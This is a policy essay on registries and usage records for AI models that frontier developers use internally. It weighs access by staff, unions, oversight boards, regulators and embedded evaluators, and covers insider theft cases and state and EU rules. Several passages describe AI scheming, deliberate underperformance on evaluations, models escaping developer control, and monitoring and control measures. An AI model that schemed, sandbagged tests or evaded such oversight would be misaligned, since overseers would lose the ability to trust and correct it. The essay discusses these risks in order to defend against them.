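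An American employer must bargain in good faith with a union that represents its employees, which includes giving the union relevant information. In *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956), a union had asked for a pay rise of ten cents an hour. The company replied that anything over two and a half cents would put it out of business, but refused to provide evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the labour board's finding that the company had failed to bargain in good faith.

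The duty covers matters that bear on wages, hours and other terms of employment. A union that asked for the registry entry because it feared a concentration of power would probably lose, especially as the two most interesting users would be outside the group of employees it represents. The union might obtain the same document for a more ordinary reason. If the company disciplined a safety tester for using the model improperly, the union could ask for the rules on permitted use to defend the tester. If management claimed in negotiations that internal models now did the work of half the staff, the facts would begin to resemble *Truitt*, and the union could ask for evidence of how much the company used the models. The employer could still try to protect confidential material, as Detroit Edison did in a later Supreme Court case.

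Few American AI researchers could make such a request now, because they need a recognised union first. An essay in IPS Journal describes how employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and face weak penalties if they fail to bargain in good faith. It puts union membership in professional and technical services at 1.3 per cent.

These laws protect people as employees, but the registry is also supposed to protect everyone else from the company's leaders. A union contract could go further than the laws do. The union at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, won a clause that requires management to notify it and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). A union at a frontier developer could ask for the same notice whenever the company puts a new model into internal use,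 and for a right to inspect the usage records afterwards. Because researchers are scarce, they might get this if they were willing to give up something else for it.

### Captured or silenced representatives

Management can win over a few representatives more easily than hundreds of employees. The representatives spend time with managers and may come to see things as managers do. Corruption is also possible. In 2007, Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former personnel director, admitted to secretly paying the head of the company's works council almost €2 million in bonuses.

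A few careful readers can replace many casual ones, up to a point. In the earlier calculation, 100 casual readers gave an 87 per cent chance that at least one would notice something and speak up. Five representatives who study the records properly might each have a 30 per cent chance, which gives a combined chance of 83 per cent if they act independently. If management wins over three of them, the chance falls to 51 per cent, and if all five defer to one chair, it falls to 30 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that each representative should be able to raise a concern without the others' permission.

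Elections are the obvious remedy for capture, and fixed terms and published pay would also help. German law makes it hard to dismiss a works council member. But voters can't see the confidential records, so they can't easily tell whether their representative has ignored something in them. Opening the registry to all staff while reserving the usage records for representatives would partly solve this. Any employee could then see that a guardrail-free model exists and ask a representative whether anyone had checked who uses it.

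Secrecy is the harder problem. German works council members must keep business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, even after leaving the council. Revealing them can lead to up to a year in prison. A member who saw the 40 per cent figure could question management about it and discuss it with the rest of the council, but could not simply tell the staff. Whistleblowing laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law or a serious danger. In the scenario with Dr Reeves, the most revealing entries appeared before he had clearly done anything illegal, so the law might not have protected a representative who reported them.

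Private contracts can also keep staff from speaking. DeepMind's researchers have had a clause that bars them for life from expressing negative opinions of the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google will ease the terms for new hires, and according to Steinhorn the company is also looking to amend existing contracts. British law already overrides contract terms that would prevent legally protected whistleblowing. But a representative who merely says that a registry entry looks worrying, or that management explained it poorly, is expressing the sort of opinion such a clause covers.

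An inspection agreement could let representatives make a few kinds of statement, whatever else they had to keep secret. They could say whether they had received every record they asked for and how many of their questions management had left unanswered. A company would find it hard to argue that "we asked about one entry in March and are still waiting" gives away a trade secret, but other staff would learn from it that there was something to ask about.

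## The case for limiting the records to an oversight board and authorised users

Staff representatives can complain if they get no answer about a registry entry, but they can't revoke anyone's access. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a board with that power. It would also decide whether the company may use a new model internally at all, choose who gets access and review what those people do with it, while most employees would see none of the records.

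The plan addresses the danger that an AI system will secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successors, and the danger that a small group will use internal models to gather power unnoticed. No single measure is expected to be reliable, so the plan combines several in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

### How the board would work

An Internal Deployment Team, made up of the company's technical and governance staff or people hired for the job, would test each new model before other staff could use it. The team would look for dangerous capabilities and especially for scheming, which means pursuing goals while hiding them from the developer. A scheming model might underperform on purpose, so the team could put little trust in a reassuring result on biological weapons until it had also tested for scheming. Stix and colleagues also want "coup evaluations", which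 would test whether a model could help with a coup and would be inclined to, but they leave the design to future research.

The team would then apply any restrictions the company's safety policy requires for a model with those results, and write a technical report and a system card. It would send both to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which could ask for more tests or consult outside experts. If the board approved the model, it would write the internal usage policy, and the team would switch on access only after that. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a step in this direction, but the company made the decision itself.

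The usage policy would limit access on a need-to-know basis, so people would see only what their work requires. It would have at least two tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would get full access, as would some AI systems. Others, such as product and sales teams, would get limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. The examples don't put the chief executive in either tier. A board that writes the policy could exclude the chief executive, but employees couldn't do that by reading a registry, however many of them read it.

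Many of the controls come from other industries. Stix and colleagues mention the rule that no one can operate a nuclear weapon alone and the way laboratories handle controlled substances. They also want to make it impossible for any employee to do extensive further training on a model without monitoring, since someone might use that training to remove the model's refusals or add a secret loyalty. Tying a model to a stated purpose has a precedent in American aviation, where an experimental aircraft may fly only for the purpose on its certificate.

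Once a model was in use, dashboards would track activity and software would flag unusual patterns, much as banks monitor their traders. The system could lock out a user who broke the rules. The board could review usage daily and audit the list of permitted users, particularly after a near miss. It would also require records thorough enough for an outside expert to reconstruct later what had happened. At the time of writing, the authors believed that AI companies were not monitoring internal use, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

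In the invented example, two people in the chief executive's office account for 40 per cent of the use of a guardrail-free model. Anyone checking a dashboard should notice this within days, but it is less clear who would check it. Outside experts with other jobs are unlikely to do so every morning, so the daily review would probably fall to the deployment team, whose members work for the chief executive.

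### What employees would see

The board could share a model's system card and usage policy with staff who already have access to the model, but it would not have to. The case for sharing them is that people may use a model every day without knowing everything it can do or how the company plans to build it into their work. Staff could also learn from the policy who else can use the company's most capable models, which Stix and colleagues think could help provide an early warning.

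| Reader | System card | Usage policy | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing board | Receives it | Writes it | Can review them |
| Deployment team | Writes it | Enforces it | Needs them to enforce the policy |
| Employee with access to the model | If the board shares it | If the board shares it | No provision |
| Employee without access | No provision | No provision | No provision |

One of the eight safety testers in the example might therefore learn that the chief executive's office is allowed to use the model, but not that the office used 240 GPU-hours last month. An engineer on another team might never learn that the model exists. The plan includes a ban on retaliation and a secure, anonymous reporting channel run by an independent third party, but the engineer could use the channel only if they first happened to discover something to report.

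A right to inspect usage records would let that engineer look up models available only to other people and see how much each group was using them, whether or not the board wanted to share the information.

The tiers also create a problem that grows as models improve, because permissions narrow and fewer employees qualify to read the usage policy just as exclusive access becomes more dangerous. If the board restricted a very powerful model to five people, only those five employees would be eligible to read its policy. If they were plotting together, no employee outside the plot would be eligible to read it. Stix and colleagues present information sharing as their main answer to undetected concentrations of power, but with five users, that answer depends entirely on the board and any government agency it informs. Davidson and colleagues would instead include many employees among the readers.

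### Why a company might want few readers

A foreign intelligence service would learn from the registry entry for the guardrail-free model that the company has an AI that will help with an attack. The access list would give it the names of 14 people to bribe, blackmail or send a fake login page. It could work out from the usage record who uses the model most and when. Without these records, it would have to guess which of perhaps 3,000 employees to target.

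A rival would be more interested in the recorded purposes. An entry for "generating training data for the next coding model", with computing time rising every month, is close to a product roadmap. Stix and colleagues recommend telling the public very little about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race. A company that learns its competitor has a much better internal model may well test its own next model less.

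The same authors suggest protecting model weights to at least SL4 by the time internal AI can replace a top researcher. The research organisation RAND designed this security level to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. It would be inconsistent to guard the weights that closely and still let every employee look up who can access them.

The number of readers affects both the chance of a warning and the chance of a leak. Suppose, as before, that each reader has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a suspicious pattern and speaking up. Suppose also that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing the records to a spy or a competitor. If everyone acts independently, the chances are as follows:

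| Readers | At least one speaks up | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Both rates are guesses, but as long as readers are much more likely to speak up than to leak, the first couple of hundred readers provide most of the benefit and the next few thousand mostly add risk. That is a reasonable argument against opening detailed records to everyone, but a much weaker one for limiting them to a board and 14 users. Some leaks would also be welcome, since an employee who told a newspaper about a chief executive's private model would be doing roughly what supporters of a registry hope for.

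American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that opened its internal-use records to all staff would have to argue that confidentiality agreements and a login page were enough. It might win, but the uncertainty gives its lawyers another reason to prefer limited access.

### Three security failures

Google had already applied need-to-know access to the files that Linwei Ding stole. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Ding, a software engineer whose job gave him access to designs for Google's AI data centres, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Google logged file transfers and used software and analysts to look for suspicious behaviour, but Ding copied the text into a notes application and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Security footage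 later showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

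A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft counts stood. On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

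A registry open to staff would have made no difference to this theft, because Ding took designs for chips and for the software that coordinates them, which a registry does not contain. The case is better evidence about the tools the oversight board would rely on. Need-to-know access did not stop Ding, who had a legitimate need to know, and the logs were of little use until someone had a reason to read them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but Ding still took thousands of pages.

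xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, on 28 August 2025. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports the company's claim that Li uploaded confidential data to his own storage three days before he resigned. He was one of about 20 initial engineers and, according to the complaint, had access across all of xAI's technology. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also says Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

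The court issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI also sued OpenAI. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything.

If Li could already reach everything, a registry would have given him nothing new. A registry could matter more for people who leave without stealing files. xAI says that eight engineers and executives left for OpenAI within a few months. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer who specialises in such disputes, explains that California doesn't let a company sue just because a former employee will inevitably use what they know in a similar job. In her June ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Law's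 *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin worried about making employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

An employee can remember a registry entry and repeat it, whereas a code base is too large to memorise and copying it leaves traces. Someone applying for a job at a rival developer could mention over lunch that their present employer has an unreleased model that 200 people use every day, and nobody could prove later that this had influenced the rival's plans. If the registry were open to all staff, any departing employee could know this about every model. Each such conversation would usually do little damage, but there would be many of them.

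The incident most like a registry leak happened at OpenAI. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

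A registry on the same messaging system would have made this breach worse. The hacker would have obtained a list of internal models, possibly including GPT-4 before its launch, and the names of the people with access to the systems the hacker did not reach. A company could reduce this danger by keeping the registry on a separate, better protected system. But restricting the registry would achieve little if employees kept discussing the designs of the same models in a forum open to all staff.

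These cases support hiding some details more than others. The access list and the stated purposes would help a spy or a competitor most. The 40 per cent figure is what gives colleagues a reason to worry, and it can be shown without names or a description of the work. A registry could list the model under a code name, record that it has no guardrails and show each department's share of use, while the board kept everything else. Staff would still see that the chief executive's office was using the model heavily, and so would a spy, though the chief executive was presumably already a target.

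### Records in court

A company can also lose control of its records through a lawsuit. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents, largely regardless of how many employees can read them. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations came from customers, but a court can demand internal conversation logs under the same rules if they are relevant to a dispute.

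A competitor could demand the records in a lawsuit. Beck Reed Riden argues that xAI would have needed deep access to OpenAI's internal systems and development history to prove that stolen code had influenced an OpenAI model. Records of who had used which internal model, and for what, would have been an obvious request. Judges can limit the damage by letting only outside lawyers and experts read such material.

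The risk of subpoenas is therefore mostly a reason to keep fewer records or delete them sooner. That is a problem for Stix and colleagues, because their board depends on thorough records. Opening the records to staff adds a smaller risk, since employees would message each other about what they read and a court could demand those messages too. A company could compromise by keeping usage records for years and the more sensitive conversation logs for only a few months. Even then, a company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting anything relevant to it.

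### An earlier proposal for internal auditors

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for internal auditors, who check whether a company's risk management works. They are employees, but they report to the board of directors and are independent of senior management. Banks often use a three-level system in which the people who run the business manage its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both.

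Schuett's proposal covers risk management in general, and records of internal AI use would be one of many things for auditors to check. He expected auditors to find practices that weren't working, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that their usefulness depends on how well they spot problems. The evidence he cites comes from ordinary companies, where studies have associated internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls.

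An auditor could fill a gap in the later plan, under which the oversight board would approve a model, write the rules for its use and judge whether people were following them. If the board had been too generous to the chief executive's office, it would be reviewing its own mistake. An auditor would have had no part in that decision and could take the usage records straight to the directors. But an auditor can only report, so the result would depend on whether the directors were willing to confront the chief executive. That would be a lot to expect at a company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

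### Who could overrule the board

A company that appoints its own overseers can choose weak ones or remove strong ones. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that an external board is not infallible, and that much depends on its ultimate authority and who can disband or overrule it. They cite OpenAI, where most of the directors who had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board when he returned. Those directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and a board that controlled only access to models would have less power than they did.

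The paper favours outside experts over employees for this job because they have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that raise national security concerns, it suggests that government officials could sit on the board instead, and a company would find officials harder to dismiss. It also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, could do the job provisionally. This is hard to reconcile with the security case, since it could give an organisation access to one company's most sensitive records when that company's rivals help to run it.

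Some of the weaknesses have practical remedies. Board members could have fixed terms, and the company could give up the power to remove them early without good cause. The board could have its own technical staff and take data directly from the logging system, instead of relying on a team whose members the chief executive can fire. The plan includes none of this, though it says that the oversight rules need more detailed work.

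Secrecy may also weaken the board. The OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return had heard very little from the directors about why they fired him. An oversight board that had refused a chief executive a private copy of a model could be just as isolated if hardly anyone else knew the model existed. Employees could support the board without reading the usage records, but they would need to know that it had refused and that somebody had overruled it. The company could commit to telling all staff within a week whenever it overrules the board, removes a member or exempts anyone from the usage policy. The notice needn't name the model or describe what it can do.

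## The case for reporting to regulators and outside auditors

A chief executive may be able to overrule an oversight board the company set up, but can't dismiss a government agency. An agency can demand documents, take a company to court for lying, and keep working after the company has replaced most of its staff with AI. Outside evaluators such as METR lack those powers, but they know how to test a model, and their careers depend less on the company's leaders. A few dozen officials and evaluators can also keep a secret more easily than 3,000 employees, which answers much of the security argument for limiting access.

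Regulators in some other industries get detailed information about the companies they oversee. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing begins. AI developers mostly send regulators documents they have written themselves. The main one is an internal-use risk report, which describes the risks of the developer using its own models and the safeguards in place.

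### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

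| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risks | Published, must cover internal use | Published, must cover internal use | Sent to the regulator, covers the model's whole life |
| Regular report | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Confidential summary every three months | Detailed report on each model, mainly when it reaches the market |
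| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act itself | Under separate EU whistleblowing law |
| Right of staff to see the filings | None | None | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make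 of those risks. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where companies submit these summaries and report serious incidents.

Few people will read the summaries, because SB 53 requires the office to restrict them to officials with a specific need to know and exempts them from public records requests. The law lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, but has no such provision for the summaries. An earlier draft required public disclosure of risk assessments of internally used models, but lawmakers removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill before the final vote. They also dropped compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine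 from $10 million to $1 million.

The invented guardrail-free model with 14 users would probably appear in a Californian summary. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A model that never refuses might well help with a weapon, so the company would have a reason to assess it.

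It would have much less reason to mention the two people in the chief executive's office who account for 40 per cent of the use. If they were using the model to plan a seizure of power, a human would oversee it at every step, and the model would remain under its developer's control. Unless the plan involved one of the listed weapons, it would fall outside the definition. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without telling the state about the pattern that a registry is supposed to expose.

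New York's provisions on internal use are nearly identical, according to Kwon and Casper, but the state adds a register of large developers. These companies must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The register will not list their internal models.

The EU's Code calls for something closer to a usage record. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's report on a model must describe how people have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But this report is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

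The AI Act may still cover some models that are only used internally. Under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that do real work. However, the same recital says the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes code for a commercial product would probably be covered, but one that executives use only for business strategy probably wouldn't be. That kind of model also falls outside California's definition.

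None of the three gives employees a right to see what their company has filed. But SB 53's confidentiality rules bind the state office, and nothing in the act stops a developer from showing its own staff the summaries it sends, for example by posting them on its internal website.

### Protection for employees who report a risk

SB 53 helps employees report what they already know more than it helps them find things out. It bars a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules for developers. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and the developer can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear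 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The eight safety testers in the example would probably qualify, but a recruiter who noticed the same entry would not. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but helps less with dangers that may be legal. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors.

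Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. A complaint about the chief executive could therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive. A complaint that named only the two people in the chief executive's office would be less safe, because the chief executive would normally receive it.

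A safety tester who saw the 40 per cent figure would have trouble using these protections, because the figure isn't evidence that 50 people might die, and SB 53 doesn't forbid a chief executive's staff from using a dangerous model heavily.

A company could change that by putting the registry into its published framework. Since SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a promise to list every internal model and record all its users would become enforceable. A tester who found an unlisted model could report a breach of the act without having to show that the model was dangerous. If a later chief executive dropped the promise, the company would probably have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, as the act requires for any material modification. Company policy can often be abolished quietly, which is one of its main weaknesses, and this requirement would make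 that harder. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can bring a case, so publicity might deter a leader more than the penalty.

### Why a regulator may not know what to ask for

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the two state laws, the EU rules and a federal bill introduced in September 2025 handle internal use.

The first problem is which uses the rules cover. Both state laws call for a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that term. The developer of the guardrail-free model could cite either its 14 users or its 600 GPU-hours a month to argue that the use isn't extensive, although the danger comes partly from how few people have access. The federal bill is worse on this point because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody,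 so its ban on unapproved deployment would never apply to a model that stayed inside.

Reports can also go out of date before the next one is due. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then in February trains it a little further every day and connects it to more internal tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company owes no special update if it has classed each change as minor. The EU rules should work better because they tie updates to changes in the model instead of the calendar. But the company still decides whether a change has undermined its earlier safety argument, so a series of small steps might never trigger a new report.

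For a registry, the most important gap is that regulators often don't know which internal models exist. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and even model weights, but they would have to know which company to approach and what to request. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because regulators need information to establish that they have the authority to get it.

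A list of internal models would solve that problem by showing officials which models to ask about. An official who read the entry for the model without guardrails could request its access list, then ask why two people from the chief executive's office were on it. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to file a list of its internal models.

### What a fuller report would tell outsiders

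In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues presented a table with four categories of information they think developers should disclose. The right-hand column below shows how the invented model's developer might truthfully answer.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Possible answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, its share of internal computing | A copy of a commercial model without refusals, using very little computing power |
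| Usage | Kinds of task, how long the model works without human steering, how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews | Safety and security testing, with a person present |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging, and whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards | The company logs every exchange |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, rules for staff, how often the company reviews them, and "Who has access to IDMs?" | 14 people, two of them from the chief executive's office |

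Of the questions Charnock and colleagues include about internally deployed models, the one about who has access is the most useful for detecting exclusive access. They include it partly because the answer would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over powerful systems has become. Regulators or trusted third parties would get details such as which employees have access, and the public would get a summary.

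They leave access off their shortlist, however. They recommend that companies that won't disclose everything start with which worrying model behaviours the company watches for, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it has, and how much of its work on training new models a human expert checks. They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once and how long each has been running, but gave this lower priority and left it out of the table.

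That ranking makes sense if the main worry is that an AI system will misbehave, since one badly supervised research agent matters more than the total number of models. It is less useful for finding hidden models. If a company reported nine internal models and an engineer knew of ten, the engineer could tell from the count alone that the report was incomplete. Adding the count should also cost very little once a company has built its inventory, which Charnock and colleagues expect to be the main expense.

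Delaney and colleagues published their reporting standard for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the same month. They designed it so that one internal-use risk report could serve all three sets of rules. The standard covers AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them, and uses means, motive and opportunity to assess each. A company would find it awkward to assess its own chief executive's motive, and the people writing the report would usually work under that person.

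Their standard also addresses part of the timing problem. A company would update its report whenever a change invalidated its last safety case, the evidence-based argument that its use of the model is acceptably safe. A large jump in capability would require a thorough new report, but a short confirmation might be enough after a quarter with little change. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update for any new kind of privileged work, even if the company thought its existing safety case covered it, and would allow at most 90 days between reports. They admit that frequent triggers could tempt companies to rush.

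Neither proposal gives outsiders a way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could embarrass them later. That is probably true of a claim about test scores, which a leak or public release could contradict. It is less convincing for a claim about who used a model the company never released, since hardly anyone outside the company could contradict it.

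### Evaluators inside the companies

The best evidence about outside access comes from METR's assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR could read the internal models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the companies told it privately what the models could do and how fast progress was. A Californian official would learn far less from a quarterly summary.

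METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could publish. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, and METR flagged redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies because its access depended on them.

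The public could therefore learn about the industry's general level of risk but could not easily tell which company had the weakest controls. METR was also looking for AI agents that might escape human control, and an evaluator with that task could spend a month inside a company and have no reason to open the chief executive's usage records.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks.

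METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site, that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

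The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

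Anthropic's reason is believable, since evidence of how a company has accelerated its research would largely show rivals how to do the same. But the same reason could be used to withhold much of a usage record, because a list of internal projects and their computing power would also help competitors. Outside readers would then have to trust METR's judgement that the withheld part was harmless.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough for this role, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would often have to withdraw from an audit.

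METR's later work is a partial answer. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But the criticism about authority still stands. A bank examiner who finds a problem can call on the government's powers, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge alone doesn't settle which records the auditors may open or what happens if a company changes its mind. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December how governments could help with who pays such evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

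### Summaries, months apart, written by the company

Supporters of staff access can accept all of this and still object that most regulators will see only summaries, which the company will write and send months apart. Employees could read the underlying records the day someone enters them.

The delay can be longer than the time between a model's first internal use and its announcement, which was 42 days for Mythos Preview. If reports are due every 90 days and a model enters use at a random point in that cycle, there is a 53 per cent chance (48 in 90) that no report falls due during those 42 days. Mythos Preview was in use at the end of March, so a report on the last day of the quarter could have mentioned it, but staff would already have been using it for 35 days. Requiring companies to file a report when they start using a new model would fix this, but California's law doesn't require this.

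Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a public summary can leave out a lot without anyone lying. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, used one of the company's indicators to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97.

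In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who had only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that they were so close to the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. Only an expert reader with access to the company found these weaknesses, and California's law doesn't require companies to give outside experts that access.

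The objection is weaker against embedded evaluators than against regulators. METR's team at Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a quarterly summary, and it can probably interpret a strange entry better than most engineers could. But the team has only six people, at one company, and their main job is to assess AI systems. Several hundred employees know what their colleagues normally work on, so they may spot a senior person's unusual project sooner than an evaluator would.

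The danger may also come from within a government. In the scenario with Dr Reeves, the person seizing power runs a federal authority, so a report to the government would go to people he might control. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Davidson and colleagues' wider list of proposed recipients would help if the danger came from one part of the government.

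There is a good case for using both regulators and employees, because employees know the systems and regulators can compel answers. An engineer who can't make a chief executive explain the 40 per cent figure can tell a regulator which model to ask about, and the regulator can demand the access list. To do this, the engineer needs to see at least the registry and each department's share of use. It would also help if the company showed staff the report it had filed, because people who work with a model every day are well placed to notice errors in the official description.

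## Whether the records would be complete

Everyone who reads the records depends on whoever compiles them. If a model is missing from the registry, the engineers, their representatives, the oversight board and the state will all miss it. A leader might leave a model out deliberately, but ordinary research would produce gaps even at a company with nothing to hide.

### Why the list is hard to keep

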